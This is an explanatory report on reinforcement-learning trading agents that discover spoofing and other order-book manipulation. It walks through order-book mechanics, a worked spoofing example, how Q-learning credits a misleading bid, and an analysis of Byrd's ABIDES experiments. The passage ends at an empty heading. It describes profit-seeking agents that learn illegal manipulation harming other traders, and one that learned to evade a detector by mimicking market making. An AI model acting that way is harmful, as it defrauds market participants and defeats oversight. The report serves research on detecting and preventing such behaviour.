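# Reinforcement-learning traders that discover spoofing and other order-book manipulation

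## What is spoofing, and how does a trading agent learn?

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places buy or sell orders that she does not want filled. Other traders mistake the orders for real demand or supply and react. She trades on their reaction and then cancels the orders. Spoofing is illegal in the United States and the European Union. In the classic case, a person does it deliberately, either by hand or with a program she wrote to do it.

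More recently, researchers have studied trading programs that were not written to spoof but might learn to. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and if that reward is trading profit, the software may learn to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, reported that a simple profit-maximising agent learned to spoof in a simulated stock market. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out conditions under which a trading algorithm will learn to spoof, and found that data from Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, met them. Both results depend on how an exchange lists its orders and how a learning agent attributes profit to its earlier actions.

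### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic order books, according to a figure cited in Gould and Bonart's *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015). An order book is the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, sorted by price. These are limit orders, which commit their owners to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a stated price or better. A limit order stays in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no stated price and trades immediately at the best price available on the other side of the book.

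The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller asks. The gap between them is the spread, and their midpoint is the mid-price. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. Among orders at the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first, so a new order joins the back of the queue. In an example from *A Theory for Market Impact* (2008), a market order for 100 shares arrives when the first limit order at the best price is for only 50. Those 50 shares trade, and the rest of the market order goes to the next order in line.

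A trader who wants to sell can therefore place a market order or a limit order. A market order sells immediately at the best bid. A limit order at the best ask would earn the full spread on top of that, but it may never trade, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) points out. The chance that a limit order trades within a given time is its fill probability, and estimating it is a large part of a professional trader's skill. Market makers depend on fill probability because they post buy and sell orders together and earn the difference between their prices.

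Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang note in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (2020) that cancelling an order costs almost nothing in most electronic markets. Honest traders do it constantly, so a cancelled order is not by itself evidence of spoofing. In Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas's data for April 2023, a balanced order book in Apple shares received about seven new buy limit orders a second, and traders cancelled about six.

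The quantity that a spoofer tries to move is the volume imbalance. Write $V^b$ for the number of shares waiting at the best bid and $V^a$ for the number at the best ask. Then

$$\text{volume imbalance} = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

The result lies between −1, where nearly all the waiting volume is sell orders, and 1, where nearly all of it is buy orders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas call a book buy-heavy when the result is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

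Traders watch this number because it tends to tell them something. If a large buy order joins the best bid and nothing comparable appears on the other side, many of them treat it as good news about the share. Somebody who expects the price to rise does not want to wait in a queue, so she sends a market order and buys at the ask while she can. In a buy-heavy Apple book, buy market orders arrived 0.525 times a second, against 0.176 in a neutral book and 0.060 in a sell-heavy one. Sell orders waiting at the best ask filled sooner as a result. These are the estimates for one second of waiting:

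| Chance that a sell order at the best ask fills within one second | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Amazon | 10.1% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Cisco | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Intel | 1.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.3% | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Tesla | 26.2% | 27.5% | 32.2% |

The effect has the same direction for all six shares, but it is much stronger for Cisco and Intel than for Microsoft and Tesla. When buyers arrive faster, they also send smaller orders. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average order size gives about 33 shares a second of buying when Apple's book is buy-heavy and 9 when it is sell-heavy. For Microsoft, the figures are about 10 and 21, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

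Part of the gain in the table's right-hand column is probably not available to a spoofer. A book often turns buy-heavy because the sell queue has run short. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang found that in October 2017 Intel's best ask held an average of 1,660 shares in buy-heavy books and 3,313 in neutral ones. A new sell order fills faster in a short queue, whether or not anybody is reading the imbalance. A spoofer lengthens the buy queue but leaves the sell queue as it was, so she doesn't get this faster fill.

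### Forms of manipulation

The European Union's official list of manipulative practices, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), puts spoofing and layering in one entry. A trader submits several orders or large ones on one side of the book in order to trade on the other side, and removes them once she has traded. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) kept this wording almost unchanged, but added that supervisors may judge a practice over a period longer or shorter than a trading day, and named algorithmic trading as a case where this matters. The change was due to take effect on 5 August 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

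Some sources distinguish spoofing from layering. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) describes a plain version, which uses one genuine order and one large spoof order, and a layered version, which spreads several large spoof orders over different prices. In this report, "layering" means the second version. In both versions, the profit comes from the genuine order, which trades sooner or at a better price than it would without the spoof orders.

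A spoof order at the best bid changes the volume imbalance directly, because the formula counts only the best prices, but it also risks being filled if a large seller arrives. According to the European entry, spoof orders often sit further back. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) illustrates this with an order for 200 shares placed one tick below the best bid, where only 2 shares were waiting, which raises the displayed quantity to 202. Sellers would fill the bids ahead of this order first, but it fools only traders who look beyond the best prices.

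Quote stuffing is a cruder tactic in which a trader sends, changes and cancels so many orders that her competitors' systems slow down or lose track of her activity. She profits if she can act on a price that they have not yet processed. The size of each order hardly matters, and no one has to believe the orders are genuine.

Pump-and-dump works through real trades. The manipulator keeps buying until the rising price attracts other buyers, then sells to them at the top. The reverse, which the European catalogue lists as "trash and cash", starts from a short position (a bet on a fall) and pushes the price down. Many such schemes rely on false news, but the version relevant to a trading agent uses only trades. This is difficult because of price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Her buying raises the price she pays and her selling lowers the price she receives, so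 she profits only if other people's buying raises the price, or holds it up, enough to outweigh the effect of her own selling. Momentum ignition, also in the catalogue, is a similar scheme in which the trader starts or strengthens a short trend and uses it to open or close a position.

### A worked example

Suppose the best bid for a share is 10.00, with 300 shares waiting, and the best ask is 10.02, also with 300. A trader wants to sell 100 shares. She offers them at 10.02, behind the 300 already there. She then bids for 2,700 shares at 10.00, but does not want that bid to be filled.

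| | Shares at best bid (10.00) | Shares at best ask (10.02) | Volume imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| After her offer of 100 | 300 | 400 | −0.14 |
| After her bid for 2,700 | 3,000 | 400 | 0.76 |

Her honest offer shifted the book slightly toward the sell side. The spoof order moves it from neutral to strongly buy-heavy. Book-reading traders, whose decisions depend on the waiting orders, expect the price to rise and buy at 10.02. Once they have bought 400 shares, the orders ahead of hers have been filled and her own 100 shares have sold, so she cancels the spoof bid.

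She has received $1,002, which is $2 more than a market order at the start would have brought. That may be the wrong comparison, because an honest offer at 10.02 might also have sold, only later. The spoof order gave her a better chance of selling soon. The $2 came from the buyers. With the bid gone, a buyer who changes his mind can sell at 10.00 at best and loses two cents a share.

She had $27,000 of stock on order against this possible gain. If somebody had sent a market order to sell 1,000 shares, the 300 ahead of hers would have filled first and she would have had to buy the other 700. If the best bid had then dropped to 9.98, selling them would have lost her $14, seven times what she stood to gain. She also risked prosecution. Her main protection is to cancel the spoof order quickly, though waiting longer gives her genuine order a better chance of filling. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas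 estimate that in a buy-heavy Apple book, an order at the best bid filled within half a second about 5% of the time and within five seconds 47% of the time. For a sell order at the best ask, the figures were 9% and 58%.

A spoofer can profit even when her spoof order is filled. If she buys at 10.00 and quickly resells at 10.02, she earns the spread like any market maker. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang simulated an investor who has five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares, in 30 lots of 300. On average, she sold 24 lots by market order and 6 by limit order without spoofing, and 15 by market order and 24 by limit order with it. The second total is 39 lots because other traders sold her 9 through her spoof bids, and she resold them. Spoofing raised her revenue by about $3,640, or 40 cents a share, on a stock with a one-cent spread. This gain is best read as an upper limit, because the simulation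 imposed no fine, the price drifted upwards for as long as the book stayed buy-heavy, and none of the other traders grew suspicious.

### How an agent learns from reward

The investor in that simulation had spoofing among her options from the start, but a reinforcement-learning agent can begin without spoofing as a ready-made option. The agent is a program that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. At each step it observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, such as the tilt of the book and the number of shares it still holds. It picks an action from a fixed menu, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, and nobody has to tell the agent which action was right.

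Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. When γ is 0.9, a dollar one step away is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar two steps away is worth 81 cents. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) describes γ as the agent's patience. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. The agent keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The entry is its current estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. Each time it acts, it corrects one entry. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2024) gives, with slightly lighter notation, the correction is

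$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The term with the maximum uses the highest estimate in the table for that state, so the first two terms in the bracket add up to a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error corrected in each update.

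An agent that always took the action with the highest entry in its table would settle on the first thing that worked, so agents have to explore. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. *Learning active learning at the crossroads?* (2020) states that the table is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate meets certain conditions.

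### Why the misleading bid gets the credit

Such an agent, in the trader's position, has two steps in which to sell 100 shares, and any left over are sold by market order at 10.00. Its reward is the number of dollars it earns above that fallback, so selling the shares at 10.02 earns 2 and a forced sale earns 0. At each step it can either offer the 100 shares at 10.02 or bid for 2,700 shares at 10.00 and cancel the bid before the next step. The state consists of the current step and whether the book is neutral or buy-heavy.

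Suppose an offer fills with probability 0.2 in a neutral book and 0.5 in a buy-heavy one. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is close to the one for Cisco and Intel. Suppose also that nobody trades against the large bid, and that it leaves the book buy-heavy at the next step. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas make the same assumption about timing, reasoning that other traders need a moment to respond.

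All entries start at zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. In the first trial, the agent happens to begin with the large bid. The bid brings no reward and the entries for the next state are still zero, so the entry for the bid stays at zero. At the second step, the book is buy-heavy, the agent offers its shares, and a buyer takes them. The reward is 2, so the entry for "offer, in a buy-heavy book" rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1.00.

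Some trials later, the agent explores by opening with the large bid again. The bid earns nothing, as before, but it leads to a state for which the table now holds an entry of 1.00. The update therefore gives the bid a value of 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.00 − 0) = 0.45, which comes entirely from the profit on the later sale.

With enough trials and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the table's entries converge. An offer at the last step is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 in a buy-heavy book and 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 in a neutral one. Opening with the large bid is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90. Opening with an honest offer is worth 0.40 for the chance of selling at once, plus 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.40 for a second attempt, or about 0.69. The agent therefore learns to place the large bid and then sell, even though its table has entries only for bids and offers and none for deception.

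Byrd also compares two sequences of the same eight actions: one market purchase, one market sale, three limit bids and three cancellations. One sequence looks like spoofing (buy, place the bids, sell, cancel everything), and the other shows no obvious pattern. A filter that checked each action separately would pass both.

The agent may need only one lucky accident rather than two. Real order books sometimes become buy-heavy on their own, and an agent that has sold into a few of them already has a high value recorded for that state. A single exploratory bid that makes the book buy-heavy is then enough for the agent to link placing the bid with that high value.

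The result is sensitive to the numbers. If γ falls below about 0.59, the agent is too impatient to bid first and makes the honest offer. A 2% chance of the $14 loss from the earlier example would lower the value of the bid by 0.28, which would also make the honest offer the better choice. So would a fill probability that rose only by half in a buy-heavy book, as Apple's does, although a real trader can leave her offer standing while she bids and so doesn't lose a step. What the agent learns depends most on the other traders. If none of them reads the book, the chance of a sale after the large bid is still 0.2, the bid is worth 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 against 0.69 for the honest offer, and the same agent with the same reward learns not to place the bid.

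## When has an agent discovered manipulation rather than been given it?

The agent in the two-step example had only bids and offers to choose from, and nobody told it that a large bid could mislead anyone. Several spoofing programs in the research literature had more help. The amount of help affects what an experiment shows about learning and about who, if anyone, planned the manipulation.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, listed whether a program could learn manipulation strategies automatically as an open question in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), a talk on the risks of trading software. The next year, he and Uday Rajan argued that more competent trading agents will act on their own initiative in more of their work. A person might then set only the goal of making money, and the agent might find a manipulative method that nobody had in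 mind. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite their warning that such agents may create new forms of market abuse and strain rules designed around human intent.

Manipulation without a human plan is different from a malfunction. A profile of Wellman by the Future of Life Institute describes the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when new software started a testing program by mistake and sent out millions of bad orders. Nobody planned those orders, and they served no goal. In the model of Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, by contrast, spoofing is the best available way to pursue the goal, so any algorithm that learns well enough will arrive at it. Better training would therefore make this kind of spoofing more likely, even though it should make malfunctions rarer.

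### Four degrees of discovery

The studies differ in how much of the manipulation the designer supplied:

1. The designer writes spoofing into the program.
2. The designer supplies a ready-made "spoof" action, and the agent learns when to use it.
3. The designer supplies only ordinary actions, such as bidding, selling and cancelling, and the agent learns a sequence of them that spoofs.
4. The agent chooses freely how much to buy or sell at each step, and a manipulative pattern appears in its trading.

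Only the last two count as learned manipulation.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman programmed their spoofer directly and studied its effect on traders who ignore the order book and traders who use it to predict prices. The investor in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's model also belongs at the first degree, because her strategy includes spoof bids from the start. The model is solved only for how heavily she should rely on them when she might be fined.

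The spoofer in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) falls between the first two degrees. Each time it arrives in the simulated market, it bids for 200 units just below the best bid and offers one unit for sale. The learning algorithm sets only the price of that one unit, anywhere from 1 to 200 ticks above the security's estimated value. The researchers built in the deception so that they could compare the same kind of spoofing across different markets.

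*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is a clear case of the second degree. Its trader can buy or sell either of two futures contracts, honestly or manipulatively, or do nothing, which makes nine actions. The model stipulates that manipulation shifts an obstacle representing poor liquidity. The researchers compute the best policy from the model's known rules instead of having the trader learn by trial and error, so the result shows when manipulation pays under those rules, but not whether an agent would discover it.

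Byrd's agent and the Oxford market maker of Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas are at the third degree, though both had some help with the size of the misleading order. Byrd fixed his agent's bids in advance at between 750 and 2,500 shares, depending on the experiment. The agent learned when to bid and when to cancel, but didn't have to learn to make the bids large.

The Oxford model comes even closer to giving the agent a ready-made spoof action. Its market maker can place either a one-unit limit order or a large one, and both lapse after one step. At most one unit of the large order can trade, so it has the same chance of filling and the same immediate payoff as the small order. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas stress that no single action in the model is a complete spoof, but the extra size only tilts the book, so the large order has no advantage over the small one unless other traders react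 to it.

At the fourth degree, Tsaknaki and colleagues let their agent buy or sell any amount up to 15 units at each of 21 steps. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last. They also describe Takanobu Mizuta's experiment, in which a genetic algorithm (a search method that keeps and varies its most successful candidates) found a pump-and-dump pattern in a market with trend-following traders. This experiment belongs at the same end of the scale because the search produced the pattern, although the method was not reinforcement learning. Both agents moved the price with real trades, so neither result is spoofing.

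### Four tests for a manipulative policy

A profitable agent may just be a good trader. Researchers have four ways of deciding whether it manipulates the market, and none is enough alone.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas define a policy as spoofing if it places a large limit order at one step and a limit order on the opposite side at the next. A researcher can check for this by going through the policy state by state, without running a market. Outside their model, though, the definition would exclude a spoofer who waits one step longer or builds the large order out of several small ones. It would also exclude the trader in the earlier worked example, who placed her genuine offer first. And it would count as spoofing the actions of an honest investor who bids for a large block, hears bad news and offers her own shares instead.

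The sequence could also occur without misleading anyone. If nobody in the Oxford model reacted to the order book, the large bid and the small one would be worth the same, and an algorithm that picked between them at random would sometimes produce the "spoofing" sequence.

For manipulation through real trades, Tsaknaki and colleagues take their definition from the economists Huberman and Stanzl. Write $v_t$ for the amount bought at step $t$, with sales as negative numbers, and $X_T$ for the agent's cash after the last step $T$. There is an opportunity for manipulation if some series of trades satisfies

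$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[X_T] > 0$$

The first condition means the agent buys and sells equal amounts, and the second means it expects to end with more cash. Together they identify manipulation in their market because only the agent's own trades move the price in a predictable direction, so the profit must come from price impact. In a real market, an honest market maker who buys at the bid and sells at the ask satisfies both conditions, and a spoofer who sells shares she already owned doesn't satisfy the first.

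Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last twenty order messages, which it scores between 0 and 1. He prepared about 2.6 million sequences, roughly 3% of them from a spoofer he had programmed. The final version uses only whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or to sell. It made 37 errors on about 520,000 sequences held back from training. His unconstrained learning agent scored 0.755 on average, close to the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing rule he wrote for comparison.

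The error rate is impressive, but it covers a narrow case. Byrd labelled each sequence by which trader had sent it, so the network learned to tell one programmed spoofer from the other traders in one simulation. A different style of spoofing might score low. The detector also ignores quantities, so it treats a bid for ten shares the same as a bid for ten thousand. Byrd acknowledges that the detector's reliability is critical, because he equates spoofing with a high score.

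If spoofing works by misleading traders who read the order book, those traders should lose money, and in Byrd's market they did. Ten of the 1,010 background traders watched the book. The nine slower ones each lost an average of $1,776 a day when trading alongside an agent that could only buy, sell or wait, and about $757,000 alongside the unconstrained agent with bids of 2,500 shares.

Those losses are far larger than the agent's gain of about $62,000 a day. Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders in each group gives a combined loss of about $7 million for the ten book-readers, over 99% of which went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. So the losses are good evidence that the book had become misleading, but a poor measure of what the agent earned by misleading traders.

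A spoofer can also pass this test. Gu and colleagues tried programmed spoofers, including one that always offered its unit for sale one tick above the estimated value. That price was so low that, in the more liquid markets, the book-reading traders did better than they would have without a spoofer.

Byrd's control agent could only buy, sell or wait. It made $405 a day, and its detector score was practically zero because the detector looks for a pattern of orders and cancellations and this agent never cancelled anything. The larger problem is that the control could neither cancel orders nor place bids below the market price, so its low profit doesn't separate the value of spoofing from the value of honest limit orders. The comparison also doesn't help identify pump-and-dump, which requires no cancellations.

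Byrd does not report a run that keeps the full set of actions but replaces the ten book-readers with traders who ignore the order book. That would be a cleaner control, because if the agent then stopped placing large bids, the bids must have worked by misleading the book-readers.

Two of the tests can give different results for the same agent. Byrd later trained an agent whose reward for a profitable sale shrank as its detector score rose. Its average score fell to 0.072, and he concludes that it did not learn to spoof. Yet the slower book-readers still lost about $86,000 a day each, nearly fifty times their losses alongside the control. Given those losses, the agent may have learned a milder form of spoofing that the detector misses.

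### Hard cases

Market makers constantly cancel orders for legitimate reasons. The one in Gu and colleagues' simulation withdraws all its orders about every 29 time steps and posts new ones on both sides, to keep up with changes in the security's value. Any test that counts cancellations would flag it. Byrd's detector might also flag it, and its low error rate is little evidence otherwise, because his simulated market had no dedicated market maker. Conversely, Byrd cites later work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to evade a detector by making its orders look like market making.

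The two differ in whether the order would still be worth placing if nobody reacted to it. A market maker's bid would be worth placing, because she earns money when it fills. The large bid in the two-step example would not be, since the agent preferred the honest offer once nobody read the book. This is easy to check in a simulation, where a researcher can change how the other traders behave, but very hard to check in a live market.

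An agent that sometimes profits when its misleading order fills is harder to classify, because spoofing usually means placing orders that the trader does not want filled. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas found two reasons for their market maker to spoof. In the first, she wants to reduce her holdings, and a fill on the large order would work against that. In the second, she benefits if the large order fills, because the imbalance it created in the order book helps her close the new position quickly at a profit. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied this second motive before.

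Their sequence definition seems right to cover both cases. A one-unit order could have made the same purchase, so the rest of the large order serves only to influence other traders. Fills can still help distinguish the motives. Byrd's unconstrained agent had rare but very large losses, which he attributes to spoof bids that filled by accident. Gu and colleagues measured this effect directly by making their spoofer return to the market less often, so that its bids stayed in the book longer. More of them filled, and its losses grew in proportion. If an agent keeps placing an order that repeatedly loses money when filled, it probably benefits from the order in some other way.

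In the last case, the designer chose or checked the setup with manipulation in mind. Before training any trading agent, Byrd tested two fixed rules that used the actions he planned to offer. The honest rule earned $517 a day and the spoofing rule earned $48,627. Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that profitable manipulation existed in their market before they let an agent look for it, and Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose their model partly because manipulation might not have been optimal in others.

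Byrd's agent still counts as having discovered spoofing after a check of this kind, because it never saw the spoofing rule or any example of it, and it had an honest way to make money. But the check narrows the conclusion. The agent's menu includes an action that cancels the standing bids and replaces them at the current price, which is just what Byrd's programmed spoofer does to keep its bids near the market. The agent also receives a signal when the market has moved away from its bids. Both are useful to an honest trader, but they suit a spoofer very well. The experiment therefore shows that a profit-seeking agent will find a spoofing strategy when one is easy to find and earns about ninety times as much as honest trading. It doesn't show how often an ordinary trading firm would build such an agent by accident.

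A designer can also build part of the strategy into the reward, even when the agent chooses its actions freely. The reward formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues print counts each purchase as income, although a purchase costs the trader cash. They acknowledge that this explains why their agent bought first; when they reversed the sign, it sold first. Since the agent had to finish with no holdings, it had to sell after a long run of buying. The pattern was profitable, but the reward and the rules of the exercise determined much of it.

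## Does a profit-seeking agent learn to spoof in a simulated market?

The main evidence that an agent can find spoofing on its own comes from Byrd. He rewarded his agent for trading profit, minus a small charge for each message it sent to the exchange. The agent traded in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator he had built with two colleagues. Before running the agent, he wrote a spoofer by hand to test whether spoofing was profitable in this market, and trained a detector on that spoofer's orders.

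### The market and the hand-written spoofer

A thousand of the 1,010 background traders ignore the orders waiting in the book. Half of these are zero-intelligence traders, which send bids and offers at random prices around a private estimate of what the share is worth. The other half are value traders, which buy when the market price is below their private estimate and sell when it is above. The remaining ten, called order-book-imbalance traders, use the waiting orders to predict short-term price moves, so they are the only ones a spoof order can mislead directly.

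These ten book-readers have delays of between 21 and 399 microseconds to the exchange. The experimental trader sits at the exchange itself, with a delay of 33 nanoseconds, which makes it over 600 times faster than any of them. That is a large advantage for a trader who needs to move or cancel a bid before somebody fills it.

The hand-written spoofer starts by buying shares at a price no higher than the midpoint of the range of best asks it saw during a warm-up period. It then places large bids slightly below the best bid and waits for other traders to push the price up. While it waits, it keeps moving the bids so that they stay close to the market without trading. Once the price has risen, it sells its shares and cancels the bids.

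Byrd ran 1,160 simulated trading days with this program, 200 of them with the manipulative part switched off. The spoofer made about $89,000 a day on average. The book-readers lost more as the spoofer's bids grew, up to a limit. How far those bids sat from the best bid made no difference over the range he tried, which suggests that his book-readers count orders well behind the best price.

### The detector

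Public market data are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell which messages came from the same trader. A simulator records who sent each message, so Byrd could label the twenty-message runs he used to train his detector. He described each message by whether it placed or cancelled an order, whether that order was to buy or to sell, the order's price relative to the best price, and its size.

He then tested which of the four mattered, using the roughly 520,000 runs held back from training. A network given only the order sizes missed 92% of the spoofing runs, and one given only the prices did no better than guessing. But a network given only whether each message placed or cancelled an order made 574 errors. Adding the direction of the order, buy or sell, reduced the errors to 92. Further facts did not help, so he left them out.

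This task was easy. Even the simplest of the six network designs he compared made only 131 errors, probably because no other trader in this market placed and cancelled orders in a rhythm close to the spoofer's. A high score may therefore indicate little more than frequent bidding and cancelling.

### What the agent can observe and do

The learning agent's state consists of seven true-or-false conditions:

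- It holds shares.
- It bought those shares at a good price.
- It could buy now for less than a reasonable price.
- It could sell now and reach its profit target.
- Selling now would lose more than its permitted maximum.
- It has unfilled orders waiting in the book.
- The market has moved since it placed them.

Seven conditions allow at most 128 states. None of the conditions describes the balance of the order book, so the agent cannot observe the imbalance that its own bids create. It can only learn that a good selling price tends to follow its bids.

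The agent chooses among six actions. It can buy a set number of shares at the market price, bid for a set number slightly below that price, sell everything it holds, cancel its waiting orders, cancel them and bid again at the current price, or do nothing. It cannot bet on a fall in the price, so any spoofing would have to use bids.

The agent receives the trading part of its reward only when it sells, and that part equals the dollars it gained or lost on the shares. Every message slightly reduces the reward, so a bid's own reward is slightly negative, and the bid can only gain value from what happens next. As in the earlier two-step example, part of the profit from a later sale passes back through the table to the bid. But this agent sells because the price has reached its profit target, not because the book is tilted.

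To explore, the agent uses the Boltzmann rule, under which it picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The agent picks actions with higher entries more often but still tries the others occasionally. The rule is sensitive to the units of the reward. If one action's entry is 10 higher than another's, the agent picks it about 22,000 times as often, so an agent rewarded in unscaled dollars can keep repeating whichever action happened to make money first. In a preliminary test, an agent with unscaled rewards lost $58 a day, and Byrd suspects that large early rewards skewed its choices. With rescaled rewards, the same agent made $405, and he used that version from then on.

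Each agent trained for ten full market days, then traded for ten more to produce the measured results. The whole procedure ran ten times for each setting. The learning rate for each table entry fell from 1 to 0.1 by the tenth update and stayed there, so recent trades always carried some weight and the table never settled completely.

### What the agent earned

The restricted agent is the control from the previous section and can only buy, sell or wait. The unrestricted agent has all six actions.

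| Trader | Average profit per day | Average detector score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed honest rule | $517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Restricted agent | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted agent | $23,644 to $120,997, depending on bid size | 0.755 |

The restricted agent was a steady earner. It lost money on only 5% of days, and on those days it lost an average of $195. The unrestricted agent made up to 300 times as much, and the size of its bids had a large effect on everybody in the market. These are the average daily profits and losses in dollars:

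| Shares per bid | Unrestricted agent | Each of the nine slower book-readers | Fastest book-reader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 | 23,644 | −118,565 | 63,851 | 1,493 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | −293,520 | 20,455 | 3,818 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | −499,619 | −73,265 | 7,025 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −546,697 | −101,012 | 7,732 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | −614,292 | −143,260 | 8,627 |
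| 2,500 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 10,510 |

Byrd attributes the agent's rare but very large losses to filled bids. Because a larger bid loses more when it fills, these losses would explain why the agent's profit halves as its bid grows from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, even though the book-readers keep losing more. Ten days of training may not include any such loss, in which case the agent's table would not reflect the risk.

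### Who lost the money

Most of the book-readers' losses went to the traders who ignored the book, who did nothing differently. At 1,500 shares per bid, the book-readers lost $5.02 million each day, of which the zero-intelligence traders received about 77%, the value traders about 21%, and the agent 2.4%.

Byrd presumes that spoofing stopped the book-readers from exploiting these traders, but his own averages don't fit this very well. Alongside the restricted agent, nine of the ten book-readers were already losing money, and as a group they lost about $14,000 a day, so there was not much exploitation to stop.

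Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest a better explanation. In their simulator too, traders who ignored the book gained from spoofing in every market the researchers tested. The spoof order led the book-readers to bid higher, and their bids filled expensive offers from the other traders that would otherwise have gone unfilled. If the same thing happened in ABIDES, the agent received only a small share of the gains from the price rise, and most went to other traders.

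The fastest book-reader did surprisingly well from the smaller spoofs. Its average daily profit rose from $2,123 alongside the restricted agent to $63,851 when the unrestricted agent bid for 750 shares at a time. That was 2.7 times what the unrestricted agent made. Presumably the book-reader bought on the false signal before the other nine could, then sold to them. When the bids were for 1,250 shares or more, it lost money as well.

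### How strong is the evidence?

The results for different bid sizes make it hard to believe that the unrestricted agent earned more without misleading anyone, simply by using bids below the market price to buy more cheaply. If its profit came from shares bought through those bids, raising them from 750 to 1,000 shares should have increased it by roughly a third. Instead, the agent's profit more than quadrupled, and the slower book-readers' losses rose about two and a half times. That jump is easier to explain if larger bids moved the book-readers more. The smaller differences are less reliable because Byrd gives these averages without margins of error. With rare disasters in the data, the gap between 1,250 and 1,500 shares could easily be chance.

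The detector score is weaker evidence of spoofing. Byrd trained the detector in the same market, on one programmed spoofer, and did not test it on an honest trader who leaves bids in the book and moves them when the price moves. Such a trader's messages might closely resemble the agent's. Publishing the agent's table would have helped. With six actions in 128 states, it has at most 768 entries, so a reader could have checked directly when the agent bids and cancels.

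A bigger problem is that the book-readers never adapt. With bids of 1,500 shares, each of the nine slower ones loses about $547,000 in a day and follows the same rule the next morning. A real firm would switch such a program off or rewrite it. If enough firms did this, large bids would stop moving the price and the agent would have no reason to place them. The experiment therefore shows what an agent learns among traders that cannot adapt, but not whether it would keep spoofing if they could.

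Some evidence suggests that such simple book-reading traders would struggle in a real market even without a spoofer. Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, introduced a smaller simulator that replays every order from a real Nasdaq trading day. Traders who used order-book imbalance did better than those who followed momentum or value or traded at random, but they still lost money on average. Byrd attributes the losses to the many sophisticated strategies in the real order stream.

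The setup also made the strategy easier for the agent to find. Byrd had already checked that the spoofing rule described in the previous section would be profitable with these actions. That rule uses six of the agent's seven true-or-false conditions, so the agent had nearly all the information a spoofer needs, and its table was small enough to explore in ten days. Speed probably helped too. When Gu and colleagues compared a spoofer that returned to the market about every 50 time steps with one that returned about every 167, the faster one earned between 13% and 35% more.

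None of this invalidates the basic result, but Byrd's claim that the agent found the "optimal strategy" is too strong. He compared it with only a handful of alternatives, and any optimum in this market depends on ten programs that don't adapt when they are losing.

### Repeats and similar experiments

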